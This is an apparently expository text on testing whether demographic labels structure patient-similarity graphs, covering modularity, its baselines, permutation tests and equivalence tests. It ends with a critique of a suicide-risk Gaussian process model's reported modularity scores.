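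Their remedy divides the weight between each pair of groups by the product of the groups' sizes before calculating the coefficient. This raises the GitHub coefficient to about 0.15 and makes those for computer scientists roughly stable at around 0.15. In the example above, it gives a coefficient of 0.20 for a similarity ratio of 1.5, whatever the group sizes.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova object to the coefficient on other grounds. It can fall when a network loses an edge between groups, although the remaining network is more separated. They propose a measure called unbiased homophily that avoids this except in rare cases. For two groups it is

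(√(ab) − c)/(√(ab) + c),

where a and b are the shares of weight inside the two groups and c is half the share between them. It also gives 0.20 in the example, for both splits.

These corrections can make the score less stable in small clinical cohorts. If 75 patients divide into groups of 64 and 11, the larger group contains 2,016 pairs and the smaller one only 55. Karimi and Oliveira's correction gives the average similarity within each group equal weight, so one unusual patient in the smaller group can change the score considerably. The ordinary coefficient is steadier, but a tightly knit minority may barely affect it. An auditor worried about a small group could report both coefficients, along with the number of pairs behind each average.

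### One score cannot show which group holds together

In the six-patient graph, the younger and older groups each contributed 0.148 to Q, although the younger patients were more similar to one another. When a graph is split into two groups, their contributions are always equal. If one group holds a share s of the similarity and a share b lies between the groups, that group contributes (s − b/2) − s², or s(1 − s) − b/2. Replacing s with the other group's share, 1 − s, gives the same result. The contributions therefore cannot show whether women, men or both hold together.

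A score of zero can also hide a difference between the groups. Suppose that average similarity is 0.8 between women, 0.2 between men, and 0.4 in mixed pairs. With two large, equal groups, Q is exactly 0. Both women and men are twice as similar to women as to men, which is the pattern the configuration model predicts from women's higher total similarity. Roughly this pattern arises when women's points cluster tightly in the middle of a wide scatter of men's points. Forecasts for both groups would then rely mainly on women's data.

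Karimi and Oliveira make the same criticism of the coefficient, which can be zero when one group favours its own members and the other favours outsiders. Their size correction does not fix this. Newman proved in 2016 that searching for the highest modularity, with a suitable γ, is equivalent to fitting a statistical model that assumes every community has the same internal rate of connection and the same rate of connection to outsiders, after allowing for each node's total. Demographic groups need not be this uniform. Differences between them can be seen in the average similarity within each group and between each pair of groups, but not in a single score.

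### Why negative similarities break the formula

Correlations, cosine similarities and some covariances can be negative. Modularity then loses its meaning because a patient's positive and negative similarities cancel when summed. *Analysis of community structure in networks of correlated data* (2008) points out that the expected weights can then no longer represent probabilities.

The formula can fail badly, as an example with four invented patients shows. The correlation is 0.9 between the two women, 0.9 between the two men, and −0.4 for each of the four mixed pairs. When each pair is counted in both directions, the weights within groups sum to 3.6, but the weights in the whole graph sum to only 0.4, so Q = 3.6/0.4 − 0.5 = 8.5. If the mixed correlations fell to −0.5, the total would become −0.4 and Q would drop to −9.5, even though the women and men would be less similar to each other than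 before.

One solution is to calculate the expected positive and negative weights separately. *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework* (2021), which applies modularity to brain networks, describes this method and its limits. The method still treats the entries as if they could vary independently, even though correlations constrain one another. If Eva's data closely track Fay's, and Fay's closely track Hal's, then Eva's and Hal's must also be related.

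MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, show that the usual modularity baseline is wrong for correlations even when none are negative. For time series, this baseline sets the expected correlation between two series to the product of each one's correlation with the sum of all the series. A test for groups among otherwise independent series should instead use an expected correlation of zero between different series.

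They illustrate the resulting bias with groups whose members are perfectly correlated with each other and uncorrelated with members of other groups. For groups of 64 and 11, their formula gives an expected correlation of 0.97 between two members of the larger group, 0.03 between two members of the smaller one and 0.17 between members of different groups. A perfect correlation in the larger group therefore barely exceeds its expected value. The same effect of size produced the ceiling of 0.06 in the table above.

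MacMahon and Garlaschelli replace the baseline with one derived from the correlations that random time series would produce. The review *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) presents this version of modularity as a workable alternative, but the choice of baseline can determine whether communities appear significant. In *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018), none of five real correlation matrices had significant communities under one baseline, while another baseline produced significant communities even in matrices generated by a random model.

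In patient graphs built with a Gaussian kernel, similarities are always positive, so they cannot cancel when summed. The same is true of the blood-cancer network, which kept only cosine similarities of at least 0.6. But Gaussian similarities still constrain one another, since two patients who are both very close to a third cannot be far apart. The configuration model does not account for this constraint, which is one reason to judge Q by shuffling the patients' labels while keeping the graph fixed.

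### Using modularity to build fair communities

Other research uses modularity to create demographically mixed groups. *MOUFLON* (Panayiotou, Muthukulam Simon and colleagues, 2025) searches for the communities that maximise αQ + (1 − α)F, where the fairness score F is high when each community has roughly the same demographic mix as the whole network, and α sets how much modularity counts relative to fairness. A high Q is desirable here because it shows that the communities are well connected. In an audit, the groups are the demographic groups themselves, so a high Q means that similarity follows demographic lines.

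In *Modularity-Fair Deep Community Detection*, Gkartzios, Pitoura and Tsaparas define fairness as two demographic groups being equally well connected inside the communities, and they penalise the difference between the groups' scores. A community could contain equal numbers of women and men and still be unfair by this definition if the women had few connections within it.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Recovering Fairness Directly from Modularity*, come closest to reversing the audit. They build a second network that connects everyone to all members of their own demographic group, then calculate the modularity of the proposed communities in that network. They prove that this score is never negative and equals zero only when every community has the same demographic mix as the population. Their algorithm merges communities to raise modularity in the original network, but only when the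 merger also lowers the score in the demographic network.

In the six-patient graph, the communities with the highest Q are the younger and older trios. Wang's second score for them is 0.50 for age and 0.06 for gender, since each trio contains two patients of one gender and one of the other. If every community had the same mix of younger and older patients, ordinary modularity could not exceed 0, and it would reach 0 only with all six patients in a single community.

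## Which random baseline separates a group effect from chance?

A modularity score above zero can arise by chance. An auditor who finds a Q of 0.03 for gender has to know what scores would occur if gender were unrelated to the model's similarities. Researchers use three random baselines for modularity, each suited to a different question.

| Baseline | What stays fixed | What varies at random | Question |
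|---|---|---|---|
| Label permutation | The graph and the group sizes | Which patient carries which label | Does this label fit the graph better than shuffled labels do? |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | Each patient's number of edges, or total similarity | Who is connected to whom | Does the graph have more structure than the patients' totals imply? |
| Maximum modularity of random graphs | The number of patients and the density of edges | The whole graph, which an algorithm then searches for its best partition | Does a partition found by search score higher than search finds in noise? |

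A demographic audit needs a label-permutation baseline. *A guide to choosing and implementing reference models for social network analysis* (2020) explains that swapping attributes among nodes preserves the network and breaks only its link with the attribute. Any peculiarity of the graph, such as a few very central patients, therefore affects real and shuffled labels alike. Limits on the score also apply to both. *Network Constraints on the Mixing Patterns of Binary Node Metadata* (2019) shows that a network's connections and group sizes can severely restrict the assortativity coefficients a binary label can reach.

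### Search finds groups in noise

In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (2004), Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed that graphs with no groups can have high modularity (Q). In one example, a graph has 200 nodes and a 2% chance of an edge between any pair. Dividing the nodes at random into seven equal modules puts about 8 edges in each module on average, and the expected Q is zero. But there are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that one of them typically has about 36 edges in each module. By their formula, that division has a Q of about 0.49, well inside the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Newman and Girvan reported for networks with strong communities.

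Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *When are networks truly modular?*, derived a formula in 2006 for the highest Q to expect in a random graph:

Q ≈ 0.97 √((1 − p)/(pN)),

where N is the number of nodes and p is the probability that a pair is connected. For 128 nodes with 16 edges each, they calculated 0.227. Their formula falls with the square root of pN, the average number of edges per node, whereas Guimerà's group had estimated a faster fall. McDiarmid and Skerman (2019), in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs*, proved that the square root is correct, though their proof leaves the constant open. They also recommend a minimum standard: nobody should treat a community division as significant unless it scores higher than the typical maximum for a random graph of the same density.

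That standard makes sense for a division that an algorithm chose for its high Q, but it is much too strict for gender, because nobody chose the gender labels to raise Q. In an illustrative case, the similarities among 75 patients vary independently, with a standard deviation equal to their mean. Reichardt and Bornholdt's theory, adapted to a fully connected weighted graph, gives a maximum Q of about 0.97/√75, or 0.11. Shuffled labels with two equal groups would give an average Q of −0.007, with a standard deviation of 0.009 (derived below). A gender score of 0.10, which means that patients are 1.5 times as similar within genders as between them, would be about eleven standard deviations above chance but would still fail the standard because it is below 0.11.

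### What rewiring can and cannot establish

Nagy, Bombera and colleagues (2026), in *A Methodological Framework for Non-Invasive Body-Composition Phenotyping in Young Adults*, combined rewiring with search. They described 1,662 people, mostly Hungarian students, by nine measures, including age, visceral fat and estimated cardiovascular risk, and connected the most similar 5% of pairs. The Louvain algorithm found nine communities with a Q of 0.63.

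For the baseline, they repeatedly took two edges, say A–B and C–D, and swapped their ends to make A–D and C–B. This changed which patients were connected but kept each patient's number of connections the same. They then ran Louvain on each of 200 rewired graphs, and the modularity scores averaged 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The comparison is fair because Louvain could fit chance patterns in the rewired graphs just as it could in the real one. Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula gives about 0.10 for a random graph of this size and density.

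A threshold of 0.08 would be wrong for testing sex on the same network. Shuffled sex labels would score about zero on average, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.002 by the calculation below. A score of 0.04 for sex would therefore be about twenty standard deviations above chance, even though it is half the score Louvain gives on the rewired graphs.

Even for detected communities, beating rewired graphs is weaker evidence of subtypes than the gap between 0.63 and 0.08 suggests. Guimerà and colleagues also calculated that a line of S nodes, each connected to its two neighbours, has a modularity of 1 − 2/√S, which is 0.95 for 1,662 nodes. The line contains no groups, but it scores highly because a stretch of neighbours has many connections inside it and only two leading out. Graphs that link nearby points in any space with few dimensions behave similarly, and rewiring destroys this local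 pattern. A smooth cloud of patients with no subtypes would therefore beat the rewired baseline too. Nagy and colleagues describe risk in their cohort as lying along gradients and caution against reading the communities as externally validated subtypes.

Rewiring can also be used with fixed labels. In *Network modularity in the presence of covariates*, Franke and Wolfe (2016) keep each node's label and treat the edges as random, with expected weights that depend only on how strongly the two nodes tend to connect overall. They proved that, after correction for a small bias, Q follows a normal distribution in large networks. They applied this to 32,261 email exchanges among 153 employees of the energy company Enron. Department scored 6.2 standard deviations above expectation, seniority 3.1 and gender 2.4. Grouping employees by the initials of their first and last names, which should be irrelevant,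 gave scores of 0.7 and −0.5. A patient audit could include a similar control, such as whether a patient's record number is odd or even. A high score for that label would suggest a mistake in the analysis.

Their theorem assumes that the edges are independent, but similarities calculated from patients' positions are not. Shuffling labels doesn't require this assumption because it leaves the graph unchanged.

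### The permutation test

1. Build the similarity graph, and choose the kernel's width and any cut-off before looking at the labels.
2. Calculate Q for the real labels.
3. Shuffle the labels among the patients, which keeps the group sizes the same.
4. Calculate Q again on the same graph.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are m shuffled scores, for example 9,999.
6. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one. Call this number b, and calculate p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

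The p-value is the probability of a score at least this high if the labels are unrelated to the graph. The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many programs omit it and can report a p-value of exactly zero. Such a p-value stays zero after any correction for multiple tests. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact when the shuffles all differ from one another and from the real labelling. Repeats are very unlikely with 75 patients in two nearly equal groups, because there are more than 10²¹ possible arrangements.

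The number of shuffles or rewired graphs sets the lowest p-value the test can produce. Nagy's group reported p = 0.005, which is the minimum with 200 rewirings (1/201). The p-value would have been the same whether the real score was 0.09 or 0.63.

The six-patient graph from the previous section can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so every arrangement can be checked. Their Q scores are −0.20, −0.18, −0.18, −0.16, −0.14, −0.14, −0.12, −0.12, −0.06 and 0.30. Age has the highest score, so its p-value is 1/10. Gender scores −0.12, close to the average of −0.10, and four of the ten arrangements score at least that high, so its p-value is 4/10. With only ten arrangements, no division into two equal groups could reach p = 0.05, however strong the pattern.

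### Chance levels for 75 patients

The average and spread of the shuffled scores follow from the formula for Q. The derivation below is for illustration and doesn't use data from any study.

Give each patient i a sign sᵢ, +1 in one group and −1 in the other. Let Dᵢⱼ be the actual similarity of patients i and j minus the similarity expected from their totals. These differences add up to zero for each patient, so for two groups

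Q = (1/2W) × sum over all i and j of Dᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ.

The sum includes each patient paired with themselves, and D is negative for these pairs because the graph has no such edges. Their signs always match, and if all patients have the same total similarity, these self-pairs contribute −1/(2n) to Q, where n is the number of patients. The other pairs lower the average a little further. Once one patient has taken a place in a group, anyone else is slightly more likely to land in the other group, and the average of sᵢsⱼ is −1/(n − 1). Together these effects give

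average Q = −1/(2(n − 1)).

For 75 patients, the average is −1/148, or about −0.007. (An odd number cannot divide equally, but groups of 38 and 37 give the same result at this precision.)

For the spread, each of the roughly n²/2 pairs adds either +Dᵢⱼ/W or −Dᵢⱼ/W, and the signs are nearly independent. Let c be the typical size of Dᵢⱼ, measured as a root mean square, divided by the mean similarity. Adding the variances gives c²/(2n²), so

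standard deviation of Q = c/(√2 × n).

With 75 patients this is 0.009 if c is 1 and 0.028 if c is 3.

The value of c depends heavily on how the analyst built the graph. A wide kernel makes all pairs about equally similar, so c is small. A narrow kernel leaves a few strong similarities and many close to zero, so c is large. If the analyst keeps a share d of the pairs as equally weighted edges and deletes the rest, c is about √((1 − d)/d), which is 3 when a tenth of the pairs remain. The body-composition network keeps 5% of the pairs, so c is 4.4, and with 1,662 people the standard deviation is about 0.002.

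### Why the shuffled scores are skewed

For most patient graphs, it is a mistake to calculate the random baseline's average and standard deviation and then read a p-value from the normal curve, because a model usually derives its similarities from a few numbers per patient.

When one dimension dominates, patients lie roughly along a line, and the Q of a shuffled label rises with the square of the distance between the two groups' average positions. Most shuffles put these averages close together and give a Q slightly below the mean, but a few put them far apart and give a Q well above it. With several dimensions, Q depends on a sum of such squares, and the skew fades slowly as dimensions are added.

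In a calculation for similarities that depend equally on three dimensions, a score three standard deviations above the mean occurs in about 1.6% of shuffles. The normal curve gives 0.13%, which would make the score look about twelve times as rare as it is. The error is larger in the six-patient graph, where age scores 2.9 standard deviations above the mean of the ten arrangements. The normal curve gives p = 0.002 for that score, but the exact p-value is 0.10.

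Related tests have the same problem. *A fast and accurate kernel-based independence test* (2023) describes a statistic whose chance distribution is a mixture of chi-squared distributions, the kind that sums of squares produce. In its simulations, permutation generally kept false alarms near the intended rate, while a gamma approximation failed on high-dimensional data. *Distance-based analysis of variance* (2012), which compares groups by the distances between their members, also deals with skewed distributions and fits a skewed curve instead of a normal one.

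The normal approximation works for some similarity graphs. *A new graph-based two-sample test for multivariate and object data* (2013) and *A weighted edge-count two-sample test for multivariate and object data* (2016) justify large-sample approximations for sparse graphs, in which the number of edges grows in proportion to the number of people. *Third and Fourth Moment Phenomena for Monochromatic Edges* (2026) gives more general conditions for the normal approximation, which cover any similarity graph built without using the labels. A Gaussian kernel applied to 75 patients, however, connects all 2,775 pairs, so the graph is not sparse. The 2013 and 2016 papers both use permutation when samples are small, and thousands of shuffles on a graph of 75 patients take very little computing time.

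### Tests that detect other patterns

A label can be related to a graph in ways that Q misses, and the shuffling procedure works with any score that detects them.

Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, score labels by how well they help to describe the network. They estimate a separate rate of connection within each group and between each pair of groups, then calculate the number of bits needed to record the network given those rates. More useful labels reduce that number. They then shuffle the labels many times and count how often the shuffled labels require as few bits or fewer. *Testing Alignment of Node Attributes with Network Structure Through Label Propagation* (2018) instead spreads labels through the network, and gets closely related results.

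Peel and colleagues' test could detect the pattern from the previous section, in which Q was zero although women were far more similar to one another than men were. A version that allows for each patient's total similarity to other patients would miss it, as Q does, so the auditor has to decide whether a difference in these totals counts as structure. The basic version counts edges, so a graph of continuous similarities would need a cut-off or a statistical model for weights.

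In *Assessing the relevance of node features for network structure*, Bianconi, Pin and Marsili (2008) count the possible networks that match the observed number of connections at each node and the observed numbers of links within and between groups. The fewer there are, the more the group labels constrain the network. Their indicator, Θ, measures how much more the real labels constrain the network than shuffled labels do, in standard deviations. They applied it to friendships in 84 US schools, with students grouped by ethnic background. In a quarter of the schools, Θ was not significant at the 5% level.

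Two of the schools had similar size, diversity and modularity, but Θ calculated from their reported figures is about 65 in one and 532 in the other. Bianconi and colleagues concluded that Θ captures a degree of separation that modularity misses. But Θ also grows with the square root of the number of students when the structure stays the same, so it cannot measure the strength of group structure across cohorts of different sizes. Standardised modularity scores have the same limitation.

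*New graph-based multi-sample tests for high-dimensional and non-Euclidean data* (2022) points out that when a label has more than two categories, a total for all within-group edges can miss differences in which groups are close to which. For example, patients with secondary schooling may resemble graduates but not patients who left school early, and the similarities between groups would show this. An auditor can calculate the average similarity for each pair of groups and compare it with the same average under shuffled labels.

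Shuffles can also preserve more than the group sizes. *Structural Covariance Networks in Children with Autism or ADHD* (Bethlehem, Romero-Garcia and colleagues, 2017) compared how brain regions cluster in children with autism, with ADHD and with neither. Its 1,000 random partitions preserved the number and size of the clusters, kept each cluster's regions next to one another, and kept the two hemispheres symmetrical. Partitions that scattered regions across the brain would have been too easy a baseline to beat. The equivalent in a patient graph might be to shuffle demographic labels only among patients with the same diagnosis.

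### Small groups are hard to test

Doubling the number of patients halves the chance spread of Q. The spread also shrinks as group sizes become more unequal, but Q itself shrinks faster. The following calculation compares two labels for 75 patients. For both labels, patients are 1.5 times as similar within groups as between them, and c is 3.

| Group sizes | Q | Chance average | Chance standard deviation | Standard deviations above chance |
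|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 and 37 | 0.093 | −0.007 | 0.028 | 3.5 |
| 64 and 11 | 0.017 | −0.003 | 0.014 | 1.5 |

The test would probably detect the pattern for the even label and miss it for the uneven one, although the difference in similarity is the same. So a large p-value for a minority of eleven patients is nearly uninformative on a graph like this.

A score that gives the small group more weight can help. The auditor could shuffle the labels and track the average similarity among the eleven patients separately from the majority's. This keeps the majority from dominating the score, although the average varies a lot between shuffles because it comes from few pairs. Merging several small categories into one can also increase statistical power, but it can hide a pattern because people who share only their minority status need not resemble one another.

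### Testing several attributes

An auditor who tests gender, age, education and sexual orientation, each at the 5% level, has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and no attribute matters. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 1.25% for four attributes. Franke and Wolfe applied it to five labels at Enron, and department, seniority and gender were all significant at the stricter 1% threshold.

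Correcting for multiple tests can change conclusions. Peel's group tested five attributes of lawyers at one firm on three networks (friendship, working together and seeking advice), and 11 of the 15 p-values were below 0.05. With a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033, eight would still be significant, but the results of 0.010, 0.033 and 0.034 would not.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when attributes overlap, as age and education do. The auditor can instead shuffle complete sets of labels, so that each patient receives another patient's gender, age, education and orientation together. For each shuffle, the auditor converts every attribute's Q into standard deviations above its own chance average and records the highest score. An attribute passes if its score with the real labels exceeds 95% of these maximums. This controls the overall rate of false alarms and accounts for the overlap. Trying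 several kernel widths or cut-offs and reporting the most striking result also adds tests. The same procedure can cover them if the auditor repeats every analysis on each shuffle.

### Unrelated in every way, or equal in one respect?

Auditors also use permutation tests on models' predictions, where they face a difficulty that affects graphs too. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* that shuffling group labels tests whether two groups have identical data in every respect. An auditor usually wants to know something narrower, such as whether the model misses the same share of true cases in both groups.

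They simulated a classifier that missed 10% of true cases in both groups, so it was fair by this measure. Each group had 200 members, but 80% of one group were true cases and only 20% of the other. Using an ordinary permutation test at the 5% level, they wrongly found the classifier unfair in 12% of simulations. When they divided the difference in miss rates by its estimated standard error, and did the same for every shuffle, the rate fell to 4.9%. They recommend this step, called studentizing, whenever one metric is being tested and the groups may differ in other ways.

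An auditor of a similarity graph often wants to test the broad hypothesis that the label has nothing to do with the graph. A low p-value for Q then rejects only that hypothesis. If women's points are tightly clustered and men's are widely scattered, the shuffled scores may have the wrong spread for testing whether Q itself differs from zero. The average similarities within and between the groups show what kind of difference there is.

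### Showing that there is no structure

A large p-value does not show that a label is unrelated to the graph. Peel's group tested in nine networks whether malaria genes from the same parasite genome were linked, found p-values from 0.020 to 0.588, and called the genome labels statistically irrelevant. A lowest p-value of 0.020 is unremarkable among nine tests, but the tests may have lacked the power to detect weak relationships.

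To support a claim of no structure, an auditor needs to decide in advance how large a difference in similarity would matter, then show that the data rule out anything larger. One way is an equivalence test, which checks that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the chosen limits. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

Suppose the limit for two equal groups is a similarity ratio of 1.22, which corresponds to a Q of 0.05, and gender has a Q of 0.01 among 75 patients. This example uses the chance standard deviation as the standard error and assumes a normal distribution.

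| c | p-value | 90% interval for Q | Highest similarity ratio in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.006 to 0.026 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.28 | −0.037 to 0.057 | 1.26 |

The p-values are misleading here. Gender is statistically significant with c = 1, even though the interval excludes any difference the auditor considered important. With c = 3, gender is not significant, but the data cannot rule out a ratio above the limit. For unequal groups, the limit should be expressed as a similarity ratio or an assortativity coefficient, because Q stays low even when the difference is large.

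A real audit would have to estimate the standard error, because shuffling the labels shows how Q varies when there is no relationship, not how it varies around its actual value. The usual method is bootstrapping, which means resampling the patients with replacement. A patient drawn twice would then count as two people with perfect similarity, unless the auditor excludes such pairs. Bootstrap intervals can also be too narrow. Using a basic bootstrap in their simulation, DiCiccio and colleagues wrongly found the fair classifier unfair 11% of the time.

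Shuffling or resampling a finished graph doesn't account for variation in the model. Retraining the model on different data, or from a different random starting point, could produce different similarities and a different Q. An interval must include that variation to support a claim about the method and not just one trained model.

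## Did demographics structure the similarity learned by the suicide-risk model?

Hang and colleagues report modularity scores between 0.08 and 0.15 for the demographic groups in their patient graph. If they used the correct formula, patients are noticeably more similar within groups than between them. If they used the erroneous formula printed in the first version of the paper, the scores are about what labels unrelated to the graph would produce. The paper doesn't report scores for shuffled labels, which could distinguish these two cases. A follow-up study ran a permutation test on a related model and found no evidence of demographic structure.

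### How the model learns similarity

The model is a latent variable multiple output Gaussian process. Each output is one patient's risk pattern, meaning how that patient's survey answers relate to later events. The latent variable is a code that the model infers for each patient. The model works in five steps.

1. Each patient has a code of three numbers. Before training, the model treats each number as a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
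2. The model attaches this code to all of the patient's surveys, so each survey consists of 19 answers and three code numbers.
3. Two kernels compare every pair of surveys. The latent kernel compares the codes, and the input kernel compares mainly the answers. Their product sets how strongly the two surveys inform each other's forecasts.
4. The Gaussian process gives each survey a risk score, and an S-shaped function converts the score into the probability of an event within a week.
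5. Training adjusts the codes and the kernels together to fit the recorded events, with a penalty for codes that stray from the distribution in step 1.

Because the two kernels multiply, the latent kernel controls how much information the model can share between patients. If it were 0 for every pair of patients, each patient's forecasts would depend only on that patient's surveys, as in an idiographic model. If it were 1 for every pair, the model could pool everyone's surveys. The latent kernel is Gaussian with a separate width for each of the three dimensions, so training can remove a dimension's effect by making its width very large.

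Training produces a range of plausible codes for each patient. Hang's group took the middle of each range, applied the latent kernel to every pair of patients, and used the results as edge weights in a graph of patients. The model never receives demographic labels, so any demographic pattern in the graph must come from the survey answers and the events.

Using only the middle of each range discards the uncertainty. Patients with few surveys look alike because there is little evidence to move their codes away from zero. A demographic group that completed fewer surveys could therefore appear to cluster because it has less data. Modularity corrects for part of this effect because it accounts for each patient's total similarity to everyone else.

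The model forecast about as well as the best idiographic model (AUROC 0.85 versus 0.87). This result doesn't show how much sharing between patients contributed, because a model that shared nothing could have done as well.

### From "close to 0" to "preliminary"

In the first version, from November 2025, Hang and colleagues described all the modularity scores as close to 0 and concluded that demographics do not explain patient similarity. In the 2026 revision, they call the scores "small in absolute terms" but add that a score can be interpreted only relative to the maximum possible for its grouping. They acknowledge that they computed neither these maximums nor a label-permutation baseline. They still treat the scores as preliminary evidence that demographics do not account for similarity, but no longer as a measured effect size.

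The website Paper Notes has a summary of Hang and colleagues' first version that lists a score for each attribute. These scores match the range in the revision. The table below converts them into similarity ratios. The conversion is illustrative and appears in neither version. It assumes that each attribute has two large groups with the same average internal similarity, and that the scores come from the correct formula.

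| Attribute | Reported Q | Share of the ceiling, 50/50 split | Within / between, 50/50 split | Within / between, 70/30 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.08 | 16% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Gender | 0.12 | 24% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.13 | 26% | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Highest education | 0.15 | 30% | 1.9 | 3.0 |

Even with equal groups, a ratio of 1.4 to 1.9 is hard to call close to nothing. Uneven groups make the implied ratios larger, and Hang and colleagues note that the demographic groups are unequal. With an 80/20 split, complete separation would give a Q of only 0.11, so three of the four scores would be impossible unless the smaller group was more tightly knit than the larger one. Having more groups changes the ratios less than uneven sizes do. With four equal groups, the education score would imply a ratio of 2.0.

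### Could chance produce these scores?

The answer depends on the widths of the latent kernel. These are set during training, and the paper does not report them. The narrower the kernel, the more the scores of shuffled labels vary by chance.

The following calculation is also illustrative. It applies the chance levels from the previous section and assumes 75 patients in two equal groups, normally distributed codes in three dimensions, and the same kernel width in each dimension.

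| Kernel width | Chance standard deviation of Q | Age (0.08), standard deviations above chance | Education (0.15), standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the standard deviation of the codes | 0.009 | 10 | 17 |
| Half of it | 0.027 | 3 | 6 |
| A quarter of it | 0.076 | 1 | 2 |

All four attributes would score far outside the range for shuffled labels with the widest of these kernels, but none would stand out clearly with the narrowest, especially because the shuffled scores are skewed towards high values. Determining which case applies would require the similarities themselves, which have not been published.

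Hang's group proposes future work comparing each score with the modularity of size-matched random graphs, citing Reichardt and Bornholdt. Shuffled labels suit the question better, because Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula gives a threshold for groups found by search. Three of the four scores would pass even that stricter test, whose threshold is about 0.11 for 75 patients under the previous section's assumptions.

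### An extra factor of two

All these calculations assume that Hang's group used the correct formula. The usual formula divides by twice the total edge weight, where the total counts each pair of patients once. The first version also divides by twice a total, S, but defines S as the sum over the whole similarity matrix, which already counts each pair twice.

If Hang's group calculated the scores as printed, the first term of the formula is half its proper size and the second term is a quarter. Write A for the actual share of similarity within groups and E for the expected share, so that the correct score is Q = A − E. The printed formula then gives

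A/2 − E/4 = Q/2 + E/4.

A label unrelated to the graph has a Q of about 0, so its score under the printed formula would be E/4, where E is the sum of the squared group shares. That score is 0.125 for two equal groups, 0.083 for three and 0.063 for four.

These values are close to the reported ones. Gender (0.12) and sexual orientation (0.13) are on either side of 0.125, and age (0.08) is close to the value for three equal groups. An unrelated label would score 0.15, the education score, if it split the similarity about 72/28. All four scores could therefore come from labels unrelated to the graph. The resemblance doesn't prove this, since the correct formula applied to a graph with real structure could also give the same scores.

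The revision gives the correct formula but reports the same range of scores as the first version. The similarity model's forecasting results are also identical, although the revision reports two fewer patients. This suggests that Hang's group corrected the text without repeating the analysis. If so, the code may have been right and the first formula a misprint, or the scores in both versions may come from a faulty calculation. Neither version gives enough information to tell which.

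A permutation test would make the question almost irrelevant. The real and shuffled labels would go through the same formula, so the extra factor would shift both results by nearly the same amount and hardly change the p-value.

### Why the strongest edges join different groups

After deleting the weaker edges, Hang and colleagues observed that most of the remaining edges joined patients from different groups in nearly all the graphs. Whether this is evidence against demographic structure depends on how many edges would join different groups by chance. With four equal groups, about three-quarters of all patient pairs are from different groups, so most edges would be expected to join different groups by chance alone.

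With two equal groups, about half of all pairs are mixed, but small clusters can raise that share among the strongest edges. Suppose three women and three men have almost identical codes. All 15 pairs among them are then highly similar, and nine of those pairs (60%) are mixed. If a graph keeps only a few dozen edges, most of them could come from one or two clusters like this.

The observation helps narrow the possibilities for gender. If the formula was correct and the two groups are about equal in size, a score of 0.12 requires 62% of all similarity to lie within groups. If most of the strongest edges are mixed, the weaker edges must make up the difference and so hold much of the total weight. That would require a fairly wide kernel, and with a wide kernel 0.12 is far above chance. Otherwise, the true score is probably much lower than 0.12, as the extra factor of two would imply. The paper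 does not report how many edges survived the cut-off, so this argument cannot go further.

### Similarity that never reaches the graph

The graph shows only the latent kernel, but the input kernel also uses the patients' codes. For two surveys with answers x and x′, from patients with codes z and z′, it equals

b(z)b(z′) + v(z)v(z′)(x − c(z))·(x′ − c(z′)).

Three neural networks calculate b, v and c from a patient's code. Roughly, b sets the part of the risk score that does not depend on the patient's answers, v sets how strongly the answers affect the score, and c is the reference set of answers that the model measures differences from.

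Hang's group warns that similarity can therefore "leak out" of the graph. If one patient has b = 1 and v = 0 and another has b = 0 and v = 1, the input kernel between them is 0 whatever they answer. Neither patient's surveys then affect the other's forecasts, even if a strong edge joins them in the graph. The opposite problem matters more for an audit. A very wide latent kernel would make all patients look equally similar and give every label a score close to zero, while b, v and c could still separate women from men.

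An auditor could look for this by giving the model the same survey answers for every patient and calculating how strongly the full kernel correlates each pair's risk scores. If some of these correlations were negative, ordinary modularity would not work on them.

In their follow-up, Yacoby and colleagues removed the leak by using an input kernel that ignores the codes. They proved that the overall kernel then determines the similarity between any two codes, so two fitted models with the same overall kernel can no longer divide that similarity differently between the part in the graph and the part outside it.

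### How approximate training can flatten similarity

Training the model exactly would take too long, so Hang's group made two approximations. They summarised the surveys with 2,000 representative points and treated the uncertainty about patients' codes as independent of the uncertainty about how answers relate to risk. According to the revision, the second approximation may distort what the model learns, as a similar one did in earlier work on neural networks.

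Yacoby and colleagues later showed how such a distortion arises in their own version of the model. They proved that treating the two uncertainties as independent adds a penalty to training, and that the penalty disappears only when all patients are equally similar. When they are, every demographic label scores just below zero, regardless of the true pattern. The proof requires an input kernel that ignores the codes, so it applies to Hang's model only by analogy.

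They also tested the effect on 36 artificial cohorts of 10 to 200 patients with known similarities. With small cohorts or noisy outcomes, the models with and without the approximation both treated everyone alike. As the data became more informative, the model without the approximation recovered the known similarities better. On the real patients, the approximation also produced more uniform similarities at all three lengths of training data. However, another model that avoided the approximation still rated all patients as equally similar when it had the most training data, so the approximation is not the only possible cause.

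Partly flattening the graph would lower Q, but a permutation test might still detect the pattern because the scores of shuffled labels would also move closer together. Hang's group published only the raw scores, which flattening would push towards zero.

### Selecting patients by outcome

Hang's cohort includes only patients who had events. Selecting patients by outcome can create a link between demographics and similarity that does not exist among all patients, or hide one that does.

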